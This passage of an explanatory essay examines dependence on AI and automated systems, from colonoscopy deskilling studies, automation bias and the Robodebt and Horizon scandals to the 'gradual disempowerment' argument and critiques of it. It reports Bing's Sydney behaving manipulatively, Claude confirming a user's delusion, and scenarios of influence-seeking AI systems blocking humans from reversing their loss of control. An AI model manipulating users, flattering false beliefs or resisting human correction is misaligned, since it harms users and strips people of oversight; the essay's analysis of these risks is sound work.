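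Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021, in a trial that used it on some dates and not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared two groups of patients examined without AI, 795 in roughly the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

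The study had no comparison group of centres that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could be the cause. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

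In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, also below the 28.4% from before they started using it. The gap was not statistically significant after adjustment, but lost skill alone doesn't easily explain it. Either the doctors had become so passive that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had lowered the rate for everyone.

These doctors had 28 years' experience on average, so it seems unlikely that they lost their skill in three months. They may just have paid less attention, which is close to what Budzyń and colleagues suggest, and their attention could return once the AI is gone.

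A Norwegian trial supports that reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
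|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The two studies are consistent, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian ones had stopped. But the Norwegian trial was not randomised either, and it can't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The trial also left out the smallest polyps, which may be the first that an inattentive doctor misses.

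*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls its results reassuring. Detection without AI held up in that study, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect and that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

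If AI caused the entire fall in detection in Poland, whether a hospital should still use it depends on how often it is unavailable. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. If doctors gain 8 points with AI and lose 6 without it, the hospital's overall detection rate falls only when AI is unavailable for more than 57% of examinations. But the doctors in the trials' comparison groups may also have been using AI on other days. If that had already lowered their detection rate by 6 points, the real gain over the old rate is only 2 points, and the hospital's overall rate falls when AI is unavailable for more than a quarter of examinations.

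### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The evidence that AI helps is stronger in breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review by Sánchez (2026), reports the trial's earlier results, in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading.

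Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues therefore counted *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

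The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it did. It did not show that AI reduces them, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI, but the difference may be due to chance. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of all the cancers, compared with 73.8% for screening without AI, with no more false alarms. That share would also rise if the AI led radiologists to find cancers that would never have caused illness. As Sánchez notes, the trial measured neither this nor deaths from breast cancer.

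MASAI is still much better evidence than the Polish study because women were randomly assigned to each kind of reading. But it measured how well radiologists perform with AI, not how they would perform if they lost it. If a health service cut its staff to match the 44% saving, each remaining radiologist would have to read about 79% more images to go back to the old system.

### Doctors who follow bad advice

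Doctors can also make mistakes by going along with an AI that is wrong, which is called *automation bias*. Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the very experienced ones.

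Those figures exaggerate the problem in a real clinic. The researchers invented the 40 suggestions and made 12 of them wrong, and no patient would be harmed by a doctor's mistake. In another experiment, doctors did about equally badly whether the same wrong advice appeared to come from a human expert or an automated system. People trusted advisers too much before there were computers, though a human adviser reaches fewer patients than an automated system does.

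A missing warning can also mislead. Ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that some readers assume an image is clear if the AI hasn't marked it.

Doctors can also rely on AI too little. In a trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases. Physicians who could consult it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those who couldn't. Nobody measured why, but the physicians evidently didn't adopt many of its better answers. A doctor supervising an AI has to know when to overrule it, and these physicians seem to have been poor at judging that.

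Training alone may not protect physicians from being misled by AI. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had each taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when some of a model's advice was wrong. Warnings may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a trial in which 72 physicians received ChatGPT's advice on six cases, three of them containing serious planted errors. Those who also saw a traffic-light rating of each answer scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating came from three other AI models, which could catch planted errors but may be less useful against mistakes that AI models tend to share.

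Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers eventually tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, even though the computers were running normally. No individual doctor or nurse could have spotted the fault, because someone who sees one alert at a time can't tell how often the program is right.

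### One supplier stops

Medicine also has failures that everyone notices at once. On 21 February 2024, criminals encrypted much of Change Healthcare's network. The company checks patients' insurance and passes claims between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. According to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Survey*, it processes 15 billion transactions a year and handles one in three patient records. The attack had nothing to do with AI. The US health department, HHS (2024), called the disruption a direct threat to "critically needed patient care".

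Hospitals still had their doctors, beds and medicines, just as JBS still had its animals, but they could not get approvals or payment. About 1,000 hospitals answered an American Hospital Association survey (2024) roughly two and a half weeks after the attack. Of these, 74% reported effects on patient care and 94% reported a financial loss. More than 80% said the attack had hurt their cash flow, and nearly 60% of those were losing at least $1 million a day in revenue. These shares are probably somewhat high, because the association represents hospitals that wanted help from the government and the worst-hit may have been the most eager to reply.

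Many hospitals had only a poor fallback. Becker's Hospital Review's *94% of hospitals take financial hit from Change hack* reports that 81% found their workarounds only somewhat successful and 67% found it difficult or very difficult to switch to another company. According to a later account by the American Hospital Association, the damage depended partly on a hospital's cash reserves and on whether it had a second supplier. The thieves also took data, which no backup supplier could have undone. Change Healthcare's final count was about 192.7 million people affected, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare data breach toll reaches 192.7 million*.

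### Debts that people did not owe

In public administration, the worst documented cases involved much simpler technology than today's AI. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming.

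Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The computer therefore counted A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she was out of work, and the government sent her a debt notice. The division was correct, but the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

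Before Robodebt, officials did more of the checking themselves, including by asking employers. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. In a 2021 class action settlement, the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned before the scheme started that averaging incomes in this way was not lawful. Tribunal members later ruled against averaging in individual cases. The government did not appeal, so no court tested the rule. The government kept sending notices to everyone else and stopped relying on averaging only in November 2019, when it faced defeat in a Federal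 Court test case.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a system closer to AI. From 2013 the tax office used a statistical model trained on earlier cases to choose which childcare allowance applications its staff should check. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's risk factors included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the staff who checked an application weren't told why the model had rated it as risky.

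The model helped choose which families to investigate, but most of the harm came from the law and the people who applied it. Officials demanded back a family's entire allowance, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. The highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the tax office, parliament and the courts had all failed these families, and the government resigned in January 2021. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been affected, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000.

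A better algorithm would have put fewer innocent families under suspicion, but those it selected would still have faced the same rule. A similar fault appeared in an American program that chose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues, as Sánchez recounts, found that it used past spending as a measure of illness. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on others who were equally ill, it chose too few Black patients. In the researchers' simulation, measuring illness directly raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Each program followed its designers' instructions, which the people affected couldn't see.

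### Horizon and the reliable computer

In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, ordinary accounting software made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when none was. The Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible for shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The public inquiry chaired by Sir Wyn Williams reported in July 2025 that about 1,000 people had been convicted based on Horizon data, including in cases brought by other prosecutors. It also found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

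The Post Office insisted for years that its Horizon system was robust. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 branch operators, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this increasingly impractical as computers became more complex, and in 1999 Parliament passed a law repealing the section.

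The presumption that a computer was working properly has some merit, because without it a prosecutor might need an expert witness for every till receipt. If a defendant produces evidence of a fault, the presumption no longer applies and the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. But a branch operator had only her own figures. To produce that evidence, she needed the records of Horizon's faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

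The presumption also rests on a statistical mistake. Suppose that in one year somebody steals from 50 of 10,000 branches, and the software invents a shortfall in another 50. The software is right about 99.5% of the branches, but the Post Office investigates only the 100 with a shortfall, and in half of those nobody has stolen anything. A computer's overall reliability is therefore a poor guide in cases that come to court because its figures look wrong.

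The Act of 2024 quashed convictions but did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it, and suggested leaving routine material such as text messages out of any new rule. The review had not produced a new rule by the end of 2025. Paul Marshall and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, had proposed in 2021 that anyone relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known faults. This would take little effort for those running a good system, and would have helped the branch operators a great deal.

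The presumption that a computer was "working properly" is harder to apply to AI. A court can ask whether accounting software added up correctly, but a language model can run exactly as its developers built it and still give a false answer, so showing that it was working properly would prove little about whether its answer was true.

### Invented cases

Some lawyers have already relied on AI output without checking it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. It warned that lawyers who fail to check such material could face contempt proceedings. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court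 decisions about material invented by AI. The database includes only incidents that somebody noticed, so the true number is higher.

Tools made for lawyers reduce the problem of false answers but don't eliminate it. In tests from 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that leading legal research products gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. The researchers chose some questions to be difficult, and the products have changed since.

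Judges use AI too. In 2025 an English tax tribunal judge disclosed that he had used it to summarise documents, and said that he had checked the summaries and made the decision himself. Two American federal judges withdrew rulings the same year and later told the Senate that members of their staff had used ChatGPT or Perplexity to draft them. In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, drafted by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two cases that didn't exist. The order would have stood if the wife hadn't appealed, but she did, and the appeal court threw it out in June 2025.

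### Who finds the error, and who has to prove it

| Case | What exposed the error | Time until correction | Who had to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | A test case in court | About four years | Benefit recipients had to disprove the debt |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, their lawyers, journalists and members of parliament | At least six years | Parents had to justify the whole allowance |
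| Horizon | A lawsuit by 555 branch operators | About twenty years | Defendants had to find evidence of a fault |
| Invented citations | An opponent or judge who looked the case up | Usually weeks or months | The lawyer had to show that the case existed |

Courts catch invented cases quickly because anyone can look up a judgment and the other side has a reason to do so. The lawyer who relied on the AI also has to answer for the mistake. In the three scandals, the organisation that relied on the computer held the evidence, and the people it accused had to find the fault. Most had little money and faced the organisation alone. Robodebt shows that a right of appeal is not enough, because a government can lose one case at a time and keep using the same rule. A false summary of a real case is harder to catch than an invented case, so the courts' good record with citations may not last as the models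 improve.

Researchers can count the cancers that screening missed, as they did in Sweden, because those cancers eventually become apparent. Nobody ran a comparable test of Robodebt, though the government could have checked a few hundred averaged incomes against real payslips before sending any letters. But a count helps later patients more than the patient whose adenoma nobody saw. That patient has no decision to appeal and may never learn of the mistake.

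A patient who does find out will usually have to prove negligence, and AI makes it less clear what counts as negligence. Sánchez explains that a doctor might be liable for following bad advice from an AI or for ignoring good advice. He cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. A court deciding these claims will need to know what the AI advised and why the doctor accepted or rejected it, and the patient can find that out only if somebody wrote it down.

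## Could growing dependence cost people control of their societies for good?

Robodebt ended because the people it harmed could still put pressure on the government by suing, voting and talking to journalists. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could make such pressure ineffective, leaving people permanently unable to influence their economies, cultures and governments. They argue this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power and each one followed its instructions.

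Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a film studio needs an audience. People also steer institutions on purpose, for example by voting or boycotting a product, but Kulveit and colleagues think the need for people may matter more. This need is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, institutions lose a reason to look after people and could neglect them without anyone deciding to.

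People would lose influence over their societies gradually, without choosing to. Whether anyone then dominated them would depend on who ended up with the power. That could be AI systems, their owners or a government that no longer needed its citizens.

### Economy and culture

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national output goes to paying for labour. Most people have money to spend because they do useful work. If AI did that work, the money would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would gradually produce more of what those owners, or the AI systems themselves, bought.

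The early years could look like a success. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while people are needed for the tasks AI can't do, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Companies and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement.

In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, *relative disempowerment*, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which widespread use of AI leads to job losses that leave people unable to pay for basic needs. No single AI system causes the harm on this path,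 so protection would have to come mostly from how a society adopts AI and supports its people.

Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them, which limited the damage it could do. If AI systems write, recommend and consume much of a society's culture, a harmful idea could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it.

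Kulveit and colleagues give a small real example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and these became part of the text that later models learn from. Some models from other companies now behave the same way after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that culture could function without people.

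### A state that lives on AI taxes

A hypothetical country raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending, and 20% from taxes on companies. Its government is considering an unpopular policy, such as closing half the universities and banning strikes, that would reduce people's taxable income and spending by a tenth. The government would lose 8% of its revenue.

Now suppose AI does most of the work, so taxes on AI firms bring in 90% of the revenue and taxes on people bring in 10%. The same policy would cost the government only 1% of its revenue. If the AI firms threatened to move a tenth of their business abroad, the government would stand to lose 9%, compared with 2% if companies had made the same threat before the change.

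The constitution hasn't changed, but the finance minister now has more reason to please the AI firms than the public. Educating a child used to bring in taxes later, but now it is mostly an expense. Most people live on government payments, which the government can use to reward its supporters and put pressure on its critics. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution would make up for lost wages but would make people depend on a state that needs them less.

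The losses can then reinforce one another. AI firms can use their profits to lobby against higher taxes and pay for media that defend their position. Politicians may rely on AI to draft laws that few citizens can follow. If people protest, the government may be able to predict where they will gather and send machines to disperse them. A government that depends on human soldiers has to consider that they may refuse to fire on a crowd.

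Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. These governments need less from their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it discovered large oil reserves in 1969 and still is one, so strong institutions can evidently survive a large new source of revenue. Norway is only a partial test, though, because Norwegians still do most of the country's work and pay high taxes.

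### Slow failure and sudden collapse

Paul Christiano described a similar slow loss in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He doubted that an AI catastrophe would begin with a powerful, malicious system that takes its creators by surprise. In the first half of his account, AI makes societies much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. A police force, for example, might use it to reduce reported crime, either by preventing crimes or by discouraging victims from reporting them. In the second half, training accidentally produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns. The scenario from Kulveit and colleagues requires neither influence-seeking systems nor sudden breakdowns.

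Human institutions already favour measurable goals. Schools, for example, were teaching to the test long before AI. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* points out that the first half of Christiano's scenario is a new danger only if AI favours such goals much more strongly than institutions do. Language models have made this assumption somewhat less plausible, because they can often follow vague requests that have no simple score, such as to be fair to both sides. But developers still train them partly on users' ratings, which are easy to measure.

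In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes that smaller harms, which people usually treat as ethical or social problems, could build up past a critical threshold and cause an existential catastrophe. She calls this the *accumulative* hypothesis, and objects to the usual picture of such a catastrophe as one decisive event. In her main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken a society until a chain of disasters destroys it irreversibly.

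Kulveit and colleagues imagine institutions that keep running without people, while Kasirzadeh imagines institutions that stop. A collapse that brought down the power grid would also shut down the data centres, and any surviving government would need workers and soldiers again. Such a collapse could therefore reverse the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues fear, provided enough people still knew how to do the work.

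### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that both accounts contain only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next one worse. He thinks they treat people as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI.

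Jedlička expects stronger resistance as AI spreads because it threatens many highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were. People who make their living from AI firms and people who have lost work or independence could form separate political blocs. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so one country could lose control without all the others losing it too. Warnings about AI could also persuade people to act in time to prevent the predicted outcome.

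His criticism identifies a real gap but is slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether a state could restrain the economy, or whether voters could restrain the state. They conclude that such corrections often move the problem elsewhere, as when redistribution gives the state more power over its citizens.

The Luddites are also an awkward precedent because they failed to stop the machines. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and soldiers helped put down the revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think a revolt could be even harder against a state with automated surveillance and weapons. Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that the gradual scenarios might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

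A toy model helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose that each year, pressure from AI reduces people's influence by four percentage points and resistance wins back a tenth of their accumulated loss. The loss levels off at 40 points, because resistance then recovers four points a year.

But people who have lost influence may also be worse at resisting. Let $L$ be the loss so far, in percentage points, and suppose that resistance weakens in proportion to the influence people have left:

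$$L_{\text{next year}} = L + 4 - 0.2\,L\left(1-\frac{L}{100}\right).$$

Starting from zero, the loss now settles at about 28 points. But if a war or an economic crisis pushed it past about 72, resistance would be too weak to stop people from losing the rest. With 0.1 in place of 0.2, the loss would grow until people had lost everything, even without a crisis.

The numbers are invented, but they show that predicting resistance isn't enough to settle whether people would keep control. Jedlička has good historical grounds for expecting people to fight back. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also requires that fighting back become less effective as AI replaces people. We can't test that directly against history, because every past government needed human workers and soldiers.

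### Slow adoption and human supervisors

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and *diffusion*, in which people and organisations adopt those products and adapt to them. Diffusion tends to be slow because organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan also stresses the large gap between models and products, since a model's test results don't show whether a product built on it is useful. He and Kapoor expect the main effects of AI to take decades and more and more human work to consist of controlling it.

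The slow diffusion of AI is by itself a weak objection to a scenario that already assumes gradual change. It gives people more time to respond but doesn't change where the process leads. The blogger oliviahelens adds in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that a gradual start doesn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies.

The prediction about jobs matters more. If AI always needs skilled human supervisors, companies and governments will keep needing people, and the first step of the argument for gradual disempowerment fails. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that let AI decide, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow.

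Evidence from today's systems is mixed on whether AI needs human supervisors. Waymo's cars still needed remote employees when the traffic lights failed in San Francisco. But in the trial with 50 physicians, GPT-4 scored higher alone than the physicians who could consult it, so a human supervisor doesn't always improve the result. A law could require supervisors anyway, but they would keep their jobs only as long as people had the political power to maintain that law.

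In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi criticise writers who treat advanced AI as if it would magically dissolve human institutions. This is a fair criticism of some predictions of superintelligence, but it applies less to the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, where parliaments, courts and companies all survive and the danger is that they stop responding to people.

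### Would shares and votes be enough?

People might keep control without working if they owned the companies that did the work. Households could live on dividends, or the government could own shares and pay everyone an income. Either arrangement would prevent poverty, at least at first, but might not preserve people's influence.

Suppose households own 90% of a country's capital and AI-run investment funds own the other 10%. All the capital earns 20% a year. The funds reinvest everything, while the households spend half their earnings, so household wealth grows by only 10% a year. After 40 years the households are about 45 times richer, but their share of the capital has fallen from 90% to 22%. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for this kind of case, in which people become wealthy while losing control of the economy.

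Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge, who compares today's owners with the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats entered the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is only partly alarming, since they lost power to other people and many of them stayed rich. But shares are worth something only if a court will enforce the owner's claim, and the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz raise the worse possibility that people could become too weak to defend their property rights.

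Voters could tax the funds in the example long before the funds owned most of the capital, so the ownership argument depends on whether voters keep that power. Retired people have political power despite doing little paid work, because they vote and politicians try hard to please them. But workers have their own reasons to support pensioners, since they expect to grow old and often have retired parents. Nobody knows whether votes would carry the same weight if hardly anyone's work mattered.

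Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what those laws meant. This is possible, but it is the least developed part of their case. They don't explain when a majority that could still see the problem would become unable to vote for a remedy.

*Gradual disempowerment*, an overview by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, lists further reasons for doubt. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem, or people might flourish under well-meaning AI management and be content with it, though Sparrow would still call this domination. 80,000 Hours considers the risk potentially very important but says it is very uncertain how likely these scenarios are.

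### A million and a half conversations

Most of this debate concerns the future, but researchers have begun to look for signs of lost independence in individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. A single conversation rarely shows what the user did next, so they mainly measured the potential for these effects.

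Severe cases were rare. The most common kind was severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion about government surveillance. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If people had 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such cases daily.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In a few cases, users evidently acted on what Claude had told them. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back to say they regretted it.

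Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Ratings were lower when users had acted against their own values, often because they regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

This fits Christiano's worry about goals that are easy to measure, since a company that trained its model only to win approval could make the problem worse. The evidence that ordinary training makes it worse is weaker. Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model developers use to score answers during training. On 360 prompts written to invite bad answers, selecting the answers this model scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones.

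In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it continued over several months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or fewer users may have rated conversations to complain about obvious mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

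Anthropic studied its own product and used its own models to classify the conversations. In a check, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of the human rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in low figures. The other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they might be inclined to look for problems.

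We would learn little about institutional power even from perfect figures. Asking Claude how to word a message to a boyfriend doesn't reduce anyone's influence over parliament, while a finance ministry could let AI write its entire budget without anyone having a worrying conversation. Sharma and colleagues suggest that personal reliance and institutional power could be linked if people who defer to AI outcompete people who work alone, because more and more important work would then reflect values that nobody really holds. They haven't tested whether this happens.

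### What would make the loss permanent

Countries have recovered from severe losses of freedom. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after decades of authoritarian rule, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to the education and rule of law that their governments had needed for economic growth. If an economy could grow without educated workers, its government would not need to provide education or the rule of law for that purpose, and the country could not regain its freedom in this way.

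For the loss to be permanent, every other way of regaining control would have to fail too. Strikes would achieve nothing because nobody would need the strikers' work. Elections would no longer change what governments did, and protesters could not overcome automated police. People would also have forgotten how to do the work themselves, so giving up AI would do enormous harm. 80,000 Hours imagines a company board that overrules its AI and sees the share price plummet because the AI's strategy was better. A country that returned power to people could likewise fall behind rivals that didn't.

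On AXRP in 2021, Christiano gave a further reason why people might eventually be unable to reverse the change. He said that by then almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would be AI systems that didn't want it reversed and could stop humans from reversing it. This argument depends on more than drift, because the AI systems would also have to defend the arrangement that people had drifted into.

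In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) expects human institutions to pass a point of no return. He argues that as governments hurry from one visible crisis to the next, they lose the experts who could plan ahead. Once too few remain, rebuilding that expertise costs more than any government will pay. In his simulation, institutions reach this point within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes, and within 25 to 35 years with measures such as formal rights to contest AI decisions. These figures aren't forecasts, because they follow from relationships he assumed.

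The hardest claim to support is that the loss of control would be permanent. All these checks would have to fail at roughly the same time, and in every country strong enough to help the others recover. A loss lasting decades could happen much more easily, and could still do great harm.

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that might reveal a loss of influence early. The table includes some of them and two others that follow from their argument about taxes and soldiers.

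| What to measure | Warning sign | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | A lasting fall | It can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Share of tax revenue from people's work and spending | The government comes to rely on a few AI firms | Voters may have chosen to tax companies more |
| Major business decisions made mainly by AI | Managers almost never overrule it | The advice may simply be good |
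| Complexity of new laws | Legislators can't explain them without AI | Many laws were hard to understand before AI |
| Police and military work that needs human consent | The state can enforce orders its staff would refuse | Machines may replace people only in dangerous jobs |
| Effect of elections on policy | Policy stays the same whoever wins | The parties may agree with one another |

Wages are a poor early warning because they may rise until shortly before they collapse. Workers' share of income in the United States has stayed near 60% for more than a century, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, so in early 2025, when they wrote, it showed no sign of the change they fear.

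The measures are most informative together. Suppose a country's tax revenue came to depend mostly on AI firms, but elections still changed its policies and its government still spent heavily on schools and hospitals. That would be good evidence against the hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues, who expect governments to stop serving people they no longer need. If elections had less and less effect on policy as the people's share of taxes fell, the hypothesis would become much harder to dismiss.

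## What keeps dependence on AI reversible?

A hospital can find out this month whether it could manage without one of its AI systems, though a country can hardly rehearse taking its influence back from AI. The hospital needs to ask who can stop the system, what would replace it, how long the replacement would last, whether it relies on the same supplier or model, and when anyone last tried it.

Imagine a hospital where an AI system checks 2,000 prescriptions a day for wrong doses and dangerous drug combinations. About 1,200 of those prescriptions can't wait until the next day. The hospital has a written plan in case it loses the system, and an inspector comes to see whether the plan would work.

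| Question | Answer in the plan | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the system? | The chief pharmacist | Nobody on the night shift has the authority |
| What replaces it? | 20 pharmacists checking by hand | Only 12 have ever done this |
| How long would that last? | As long as necessary | About two weeks, with everyone working every day |
| Does it share a supplier or model? | No | The pharmacists look up drug combinations in software that runs on the same model |
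| When did anyone last try it? | No date | Three years ago, for an hour |

A practised pharmacist can check 15 prescriptions an hour by hand, and a 35-hour week averages five hours a day. On paper, the hospital can therefore check

$$20 \times 5 \times 15 = 1{,}500$$

prescriptions a day indefinitely, which covers all the urgent ones. But 12 pharmacists working those hours would manage only 900. If they worked eight hours every day they would reach 1,440, and few people could keep that up for more than about two weeks.

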